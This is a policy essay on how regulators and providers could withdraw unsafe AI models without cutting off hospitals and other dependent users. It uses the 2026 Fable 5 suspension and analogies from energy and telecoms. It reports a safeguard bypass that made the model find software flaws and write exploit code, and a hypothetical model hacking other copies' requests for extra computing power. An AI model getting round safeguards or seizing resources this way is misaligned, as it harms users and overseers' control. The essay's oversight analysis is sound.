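Regulators let the company refill the Aliso Canyon field in July 2017. They had made it safer by requiring every well to pass a set of tests or go out of use, and by allowing gas to flow only through a well's inner tube, so that the outer casing would act as a second barrier. But the independent investigation into the leak wasn't finished until May 2019. It found that corrosion had burst the casing, and that the company had not properly investigated more than 60 earlier leaks at the field. Regulators had therefore reopened the field before they knew why the well had failed. The NRC, by contrast, won't let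 a reactor run outside its licence unless the operator can show that it understands the cause of the problem.

The CPUC then loosened the restrictions in stages. In 2017 it had allowed the company to take gas from the field only as a last resort, and in 2019 it relaxed that rule. It also raised the storage limit several times, from 23.6 billion cubic feet in 2017 to 68.6 billion in 2023, or about 80% of the field's capacity. Southern California Gas and its parent company agreed in 2021 to pay up to $1.8 billion to settle claims from more than 35,000 people, but the field stayed open. In December 2024 the CPUC adopted a plan to consider closing it once peak demand for gas had fallen far enough.

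Regulators made the wells safer but didn't set a firm date to stop relying on them. If an AI regulator lets hospitals keep using a flawed model because they have no alternative, it should also set a deadline for getting one. Otherwise the hospitals will probably be just as dependent on the model when the permission comes up for renewal.

### When does safety win?

| Case | Limit set in advance? | Substitute ready? | Result |
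|---|---|---|---|
| Millstone, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Shut down within hours |
| Turkey Point, 2014 | Yes | No | Ran above its limit under conditions, then got a higher limit |
| California power cuts, 2019 | No fixed limit from the regulator | No | The utility cut the power anyway |
| Huawei in Britain | No | Only after years of work | More than seven years from decision to final deadline |
| Aliso Canyon | No | Not at first | Stayed open, and gradually returned to most of its capacity |

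Safety took priority over continued service soonest at Millstone, which had both an agreed limit and a substitute. Britain and Los Angeles had neither at the start, and both left the hazard in place for years. These are only five cases, all of them famous, and regulators must also have closed many dangerous services without anyone outside the industry noticing.

The limit at Turkey Point was still useful even though the regulator waived it. The company had to ask for permission within hours, explain the cause and accept a new ceiling three degrees higher. At Aliso Canyon, the company had not had to stop and explain itself after dozens of earlier leaks.

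The Huawei case shows that a substitute on the market isn't enough. Ericsson and Nokia were selling 5G equipment all along, but phone companies needed years to install it. A hospital would have the same problem with a rival AI model that it could buy but has never tested.

California's power cuts don't fit the pattern. Customers had no substitute and the regulator had set no fixed limit, yet PG&E switched off the lines. A likely reason is that wildfire claims had just driven the company into bankruptcy, while customers bore most of the cost of a power cut, such as spoiled food and lost business. This gave PG&E an incentive to cut power too readily. AI providers mostly have the opposite incentive, because they lose revenue when they withdraw a model and few of them have paid much for the harm their models cause. If courts made them as heavily liable as PG&E was for fires, some might start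 to withdraw models from hospitals at the first sign of a problem.

Regulators also need to check who says a service is indispensable. The federal government has kept several coal plants open without any sign that grid operators had asked it to. By contrast, when a nuclear operator asks the NRC for permission to keep running because of severe weather, it must name the official outside the company who declared the emergency, so that the NRC can confirm it. An AI provider that wants to keep a flawed model running should likewise need the hospitals that use it, or the agency that oversees them, to say they can't manage without it.

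### A model's danger is harder to measure

At Millstone, the plant's owner got the NRC to change how the temperature readings were averaged, but nobody doubted that the water was close to 75°F or that warmer water cools a reactor less well. With an AI model, experts may disagree about whether there is any danger at all. Two teams can test whether the same model helps with biological weapons and get different results because one team wrote better prompts or gave the model more tools. A provider about to lose a profitable model would have a strong incentive to challenge the test.

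Huawei's equipment is the closest of these cases to AI models, because its hazard was also in dispute. Britain acted because its experts could no longer check the equipment well enough to manage the risk. It hadn't proved that Huawei had sabotaged anything.

Nuclear rules apply the same idea more precisely by requiring a limiting condition for the instruments that warn the control room of serious damage to the boundary around the reactor's cooling water. If those instruments fail, the reactor may have to shut down even if nothing is leaking.

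An AI regulator could set limits of this kind today. A provider would have to stop serving hospitals, or move them to a fallback, if a required filter was offline for more than an hour, the system that monitors the model's actions stopped recording, or independent evaluators lost the access they needed. Engineers can check these conditions in minutes, while it could take months to determine whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

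Such limits wouldn't catch faults that the monitors can't detect, such as slightly wrong drug doses. Officials would sometimes have to act on disputed evidence of these faults, and the provider would need a quick appeal in case the officials were wrong.

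## How could an unsafe model be withdrawn without cutting off those who rely on it?

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer, without notice. This did little damage, mainly because the models were three days old. Withdrawing a model that hospitals had used for a year would be much harder, and providers, hospitals and regulators would have to prepare for it well in advance.

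### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

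The letter gave no details of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it find security flaws in software. In one case it also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile users could get around the safeguards too.

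In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would comply but called the bypass narrow. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. It supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process. In Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

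This defence can be consistent with Anthropic's description of the model's abilities as unusually dangerous, though the law firm Mishcon de Reya found the combination awkward in *Who pulls the plug* (2026). Without safeguards, the model may be far more dangerous than its rivals, even if this bypass reached only its milder abilities.

The government relied on export law, under which giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence.

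The department has often used such letters to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog casts doubt on whether the law fits an AI model that people use over the internet, since users receive the model's answers, not the model itself.

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best case for the government: if a bypass might give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, officials should stop access first and argue about the technical details later. That is reasonable when the danger is serious, but Commerce could have described the fault in its letter without losing any time, and Anthropic would then have known what to fix. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told Congress that other agencies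 had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also refused more harmless coding requests. When the filter blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

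Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that a single filter ended an 18-day standoff. If the letter had described the technique, Anthropic could probably have blocked most security-related coding requests on the first night and kept Fable available for everything else while it trained a better filter.

### Why did so few customers suffer?

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but few of them depended on it yet. Forrester's *Total Recall* explains that most companies had not had time to build it into their products in any important way. Those that had could go back to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale throughout.

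Some customers were more exposed. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that owners of software that automatically adopts the newest model may not know which model it uses. Even switching to a familiar model may require a company to repeat its own tests or check its promises to customers.

Earlier emergency withdrawals also involved very new models. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment corrections*, 2023). Few customers relied on either model.

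So the Fable case doesn't show what would happen if a provider suddenly withdrew a version that 400 hospitals had used for a year. By then the hospitals would have adapted their software to its answers and reassigned the staff who used to do the work. The provider might also have retired the previous version. In addition, a filter could deal with Fable's problem, whereas a fault in a model's weights might take months to repair.

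### Restricting a model in stages

Switching a model off is the most drastic of several options. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe five ways a provider can restrict a model after release. The table shows how each might affect a hospital's prescribing tool.

| Restriction | What the provider might do | Effect on the prescribing tool |
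|---|---|---|
| Users | Block suspected attackers, or serve only an approved list | None, if the hospital is on the list |
| Frequency | Limit the number of requests per hour | Delays at busy times |
| Capabilities or features | Filter some answers, or limit how much text the model can take in | May fail on long patient records |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or stop the model from operating other software | Stops, while less sensitive services continue |
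| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, perhaps along with older versions | Stops unless a fallback takes over |

The right way to restrict a model depends on the danger it poses. A limit on requests would slow down a hacking campaign that needs millions of them, but it would do little about a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent in a single answer. Restricting access to approved users would address that danger fairly well, because hospitals could keep the model while the public lost it. If the model gives wrong drug doses, the provider should instead withdraw it from hospitals first.

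An approved list has its own weaknesses. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues describe, a company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers but decides against it because attackers could break into those customers' accounts. A provider also has to know who its customers are. It could verify 400 hospitals in advance much more easily than check every user's nationality, but this would not have satisfied the June order, because American hospitals employ foreign nationals.

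### What should stay available?

A law to protect those who rely on a model should guarantee that they can still do the task they use it for, while leaving the provider free to withdraw any version. For example, it could require that a hospital always be able to check a prescription for dangerous interactions within ten minutes. If version 5 of a model turned out to be unsafe, the hospital could use an older model, a rival's model or a pharmacist with a reference book. If the law instead required version 5 to stay online, nobody could comply safely.

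British financial regulators already require banks to identify their most important services and decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within those limits in severe but plausible scenarios. The law firm Mishcon de Reya expects regulators to ask firms with such duties about their dependence on a single AI provider.

The operator would need the provider's help, because the provider controls the model and usually learns of a fault first. Under an arrangement sometimes called "safe fallback", the provider would have a plan to move customers from a dangerous model to a weaker one that it understands better, or to a system without AI, until it had fixed the fault. Regulators would require such a plan for important uses, much as they require hospitals to have backup power.

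Suppose a provider gets credible evidence that its newest model is helping attackers break into the networks it is supposed to guard. Within the hour, the provider moves its cyber-defence customers to an older model, using instructions the provider has already adapted for that model. Human analysts watch the networks more closely until the danger passes. A company that uses the newest model to write advertisements might not need to change anything.

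A regulator would first have to find out which functions depend on a model. New York's regulators have begun to look at this in electricity and other utilities. They have warned that using AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

Pendleton and colleagues argue that infrastructure operators should act now, because AI will gradually replace workers and leave fewer people able to step in or reverse a mistake. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyber threats they still struggle with. The comparison is good. A hospital can design a fallback fairly cheaply while it is installing an AI system, but once it has reorganised its pharmacy around the system, it would have to rebuild part of the old arrangement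 to have a fallback.

### How sure must anyone be?

Evidence that a model is unsafe will often be incomplete, so someone has to decide how much suspicion justifies withdrawing it. Suppose withdrawal costs the provider and its customers $40 million a day, and the model would do $200 million of harm a day if it really were unsafe. Withdrawal is worthwhile if the chance that the model is unsafe is higher than this:

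break-even chance = daily cost of withdrawal ÷ daily harm that withdrawal would prevent

Without a fallback, the break-even chance is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%. A fallback that preserves 80% of the model's value cuts the cost of withdrawal to $8 million a day and the break-even chance to 4%. The table also shows two cases in which the fallback works less well than planned.

| Situation | Daily cost | Daily harm prevented | Break-even chance |
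|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | $40 million | $200 million | 20% |
| Fallback preserves 80% of the value | $8 million | $200 million | 4% |
| Untested fallback preserves only 30% | $28 million | $200 million | 14% |
| Fallback preserves 80%, but does half the harm itself | $8 million | $100 million | 8% |

These figures are invented, but they show why a fallback matters even if nobody ever uses it. A provider with a good fallback can act on a weak suspicion instead of having to wait for stronger evidence while the model may be hurting people.

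Milder restrictions are worthwhile at even lower levels of suspicion. If a stricter filter would prevent all the harm and cost customers only $1 million a day, the break-even chance would be 0.5%. Consistent with this, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as filters and a high one for shutdown.

A low threshold also means many false alarms. If a provider withdrew a model each time there was exactly a 4% chance that it was unsafe, 24 out of 25 withdrawals would turn out to be unnecessary. On these figures the provider would still have been right to act each time, but its customers might disagree.

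The formula is less useful for catastrophes. If an unsafe model could do $200 billion of harm a day, a 1 in 5,000 chance that a model is unsafe would justify withdrawing it even without a fallback, and nobody can measure a probability that small. Taken literally, the formula might justify withdrawing every powerful model, so providers and regulators need to agree on specific evidence that would trigger action.

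### Agreeing on the triggers

O'Brien and colleagues give an example involving biological weapons. If a provider had clear evidence that someone had used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism by methods that would also work for a dangerous one, it would call an emergency meeting. It would limit the model to an approved list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem.

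The June dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what other available tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

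The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first question, because other models could produce the same results. A common scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

But the first question compares a bypass with the tools already on the market, so the same bypass would score lower each time a rival released a more dangerous model. After a few such releases, a bypass that once justified a shutdown might count as minor. Regulators should therefore set some limits that don't change with the market, such as a ban on giving anyone working instructions for a nerve agent. They should also keep some triggers that don't depend on the model's abilities, such as the failure of a required filter.

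### Who can stop a model, and who can restart it?

Toyota lets any worker on a production line pull a cord to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest AI companies could similarly share the power to stop a model. In one of their scenarios, a model has been getting more computing power by hacking into requests meant for other copies of itself. More than 3% of its answers are now unsatisfactory, which automatically cuts off all but essential customers. By 5 a.m., the security team works out that there has been a break-in. The company's senior managers are asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down without waiting for them.

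The engineer on call, the regulator and the hospital should each be able to stop the model in listed uses such as prescribing. The engineer could withdraw it from everyone, and the regulator could order the same. A hospital could stop only its own use, but wouldn't need anyone's permission.

Restarting a model should be harder than withdrawing it. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing first, ideally with outside experts, and an extremely high bar for any model found capable of causing a catastrophe. Drug trials follow a similar rule. After AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials in 2020, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of them.

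A slow restart after a false alarm is expensive, and a government could also use the power to withdraw models to punish a company. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived, and Bove reports that its chief executive had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. The order came without written reasons, which made it hard for outsiders to rule out a political motive. A regulator ordering a withdrawal should have to describe the fault to the provider in writing within a day, and an independent panel should review the order within a week.

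The order also has to reach every copy of the model, including those sold through other companies' clouds. Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check whether these services might still be sending requests to a suspended model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend contracts that require any partner holding a model's weights to apply the developer's restrictions.

### Practising the switch

A fallback that nobody has tried may fail when it is needed. Forrester recommends testing fallback models in advance and listing every task that depends on a particular model, including tasks inside software bought from other companies. Netflix goes further and deliberately shuts down some of its servers during working hours to make sure its service keeps running.

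A hospital could run its prescribing tool on the fallback for an hour every three months. It would record how long the switch took, which answers its software couldn't read, and whether the doctors knew what had changed. It should also practise switching back, which can cause new errors.

In the example above, the fallback loses $8 million of value a day, so four one-hour drills a year for all customers would cost about $1.3 million. If drills raised the share of value that the fallback preserves from 30% to 80%, they would save $20 million on each day of a real withdrawal. They would pay for themselves if the provider had to withdraw a model for one day every 15 years.

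Withdrawing an AI agent takes extra care. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* draws attention to work that is already under way when someone stops an AI system. Suppose an agent at a water company has scheduled a change in chlorine levels for 3 a.m. Switching off the model at midnight doesn't cancel the change, and the fallback may have no record of it. The company needs a list of unfinished tasks and a person to decide which ones to cancel.

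Sometimes the fallback is a person, but people forget skills they no longer use. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, recalls that many American states' unemployment systems still ran on COBOL, an old programming language, when the pandemic began. Few younger programmers knew it, so states had to call people out of retirement to keep paying benefits. Price proposes a reserve of workers trained for essential jobs, and warns against assuming that AI will soon make them unnecessary. Hospitals still needed radiologists a decade after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them.

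Even skilled staff would work more slowly than the model. If a group of hospitals uses a model to check 10,000 prescriptions a day and a pharmacist can check 160, replacing the model would take 63 pharmacists. The group probably couldn't find them at short notice. It could plan to check only the riskiest tenth by hand, which would take about seven pharmacists, but it would have to decide in advance which prescriptions those were.

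### Who pays for a false alarm?

Mishcon de Reya notes that many contracts already let a provider suspend service to comply with the law. A provider that suspends service on its own suspicion may be less protected, especially if a large customer has negotiated a strict uptime guarantee. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to write emergency restrictions into their contracts and exclude those restrictions from uptime guarantees. If Congress required providers to maintain service, the law would need the same exception, because a contract can't override a statute.

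The law could protect a provider from claims over withdrawing a model in good faith. To qualify, the provider would have to record its evidence at the time, use the narrowest measure likely to work, move customers to the agreed fallback and tell the regulator promptly. A provider that withdrew a model because it was short of chips wouldn't qualify. The protection also wouldn't cover harm the model caused before the provider withdrew it.

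This protection would greatly change the provider's incentives. Suppose that, without a fallback, $10 million of the $40 million daily cost of withdrawal falls on the provider and the rest on its customers, and that the provider expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm from an unsafe model, or $20 million a day. If customers could sue for their losses, withdrawal would cost the provider $40 million a day and save it at most $20 million. It would lose money by withdrawing the model even if it were certain that the model was unsafe.

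With legal protection, the provider's cost falls to $10 million, and withdrawal pays once the chance that the model is unsafe passes 50%. That threshold is better, but still much higher than the 20% that would be best for everyone together.

Making the provider pay for all the harm would cut its break-even chance to 5%, which is too low and would give it the same incentive PG&E had to stop service too readily. If courts start holding providers fully liable for the harm their models cause, lawmakers should reduce the protection, for instance by requiring providers to pay for their customers' fallbacks.

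Providers could also share the losses. Shipowners have long insured one another through mutual clubs, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar club to compensate AI companies that have to withdraw a model. This might help a cautious company that would otherwise lose customers to a reckless one. But a club with only about five large members couldn't spread the risk widely, and it might run out of money if a shared flaw forced several of them to withdraw models at once.

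### What if the fallback has the same flaw?

Opus 4.8, the model customers could fall back on in June, could find the same software flaws as Fable. If this ability was too dangerous for foreigners to use, as the government claimed, leaving Opus on sale made little sense. The government's best answer is that Fable was much more capable, so a bypass that worked for a mild request might later have worked for a far more dangerous one.

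A provider's models often share training data and methods, so an older version may well have the same faults as a newer one. In the scenario about the model that hacked into other requests, the company refuses to restore any earlier version until it knows whether that version could do the same. A provider should therefore run a quick test for the specific fault before moving customers to a fallback. If the fallback has the fault, the provider should move them to a different company's model or a manual process instead.

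Another company's model is less likely to have the same flaw, but it isn't fully independent. As with outages, failures that two providers share matter more than failures limited to one.

Older models can also be less safe in other ways. Anthropic said its tests showed that Fable's safeguards worked substantially better than those of any earlier model on the market. A less capable model with weaker safeguards may still be the safer choice when the danger comes from a model's abilities, such as hacking, but it may not be when the danger is ordinary mistakes. If a new model recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 10,000 answers and the old one does so in two, going back would double the number of dangerous recommendations. The provider needs to know both error rates before it decides whether to go back to the old model.

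Computing capacity also limits the choice of replacement. A provider that goes back to its own older model can run it on the chips it has just freed, but a rival would need spare chips. Reserving chips for hospitals would cost about as much as keeping an old version running for them, roughly $13,000 per hospital a year, which seems affordable. Reserving enough for all of a large provider's customers would mean leaving whole data centres idle, so regulators should require reserves only for listed uses. Other customers would have to wait or use a smaller model.

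### Open-weight models

A hospital could avoid much of this by running an open-weight model on its own computers. No provider could switch it off, and it would keep working if the internet failed. Forrester advises companies to explore running models locally for this reason. It warns that replacing an American provider with a European or Chinese one mostly swaps one government's control for another's. The hospital would need its own hardware, people who could maintain the model, and the filters and monitoring that a provider normally runs.

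The same independence makes an unsafe open-weight model almost impossible to withdraw. The developer can stop offering it for download, publish a warning and release a corrected version, but it can't remove the copies people already have. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because restrictions on them would be largely unenforceable.

Cloud companies could enforce some withdrawals. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large AI services, including those based on open models, run in big data centres owned by cloud companies, which could refuse to host a version known to be dangerous. This could stop a business that serves millions of people, but not a small group of attackers with their own machines, who may be the government's main worry.

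Open models also limit what withdrawing a closed model can achieve. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, was among the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, so the June order could not have taken that ability away from foreigners. Withdrawing a closed model still helps when that model can do something dangerous that no open model can, but the benefit lasts only until an open model catches up.

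Developers should test a model more thoroughly before releasing its weights than before selling access to it, because they can't take the weights back once others have downloaded them. Hospitals that use open models also need to hear about faults. Carmakers can write to the owners of a defective car because governments keep registers of car owners, but nobody keeps a similar list for open-weight models. A regulator could start one by requiring any operator that runs such a model for a listed use to register the exact version and an emergency contact.
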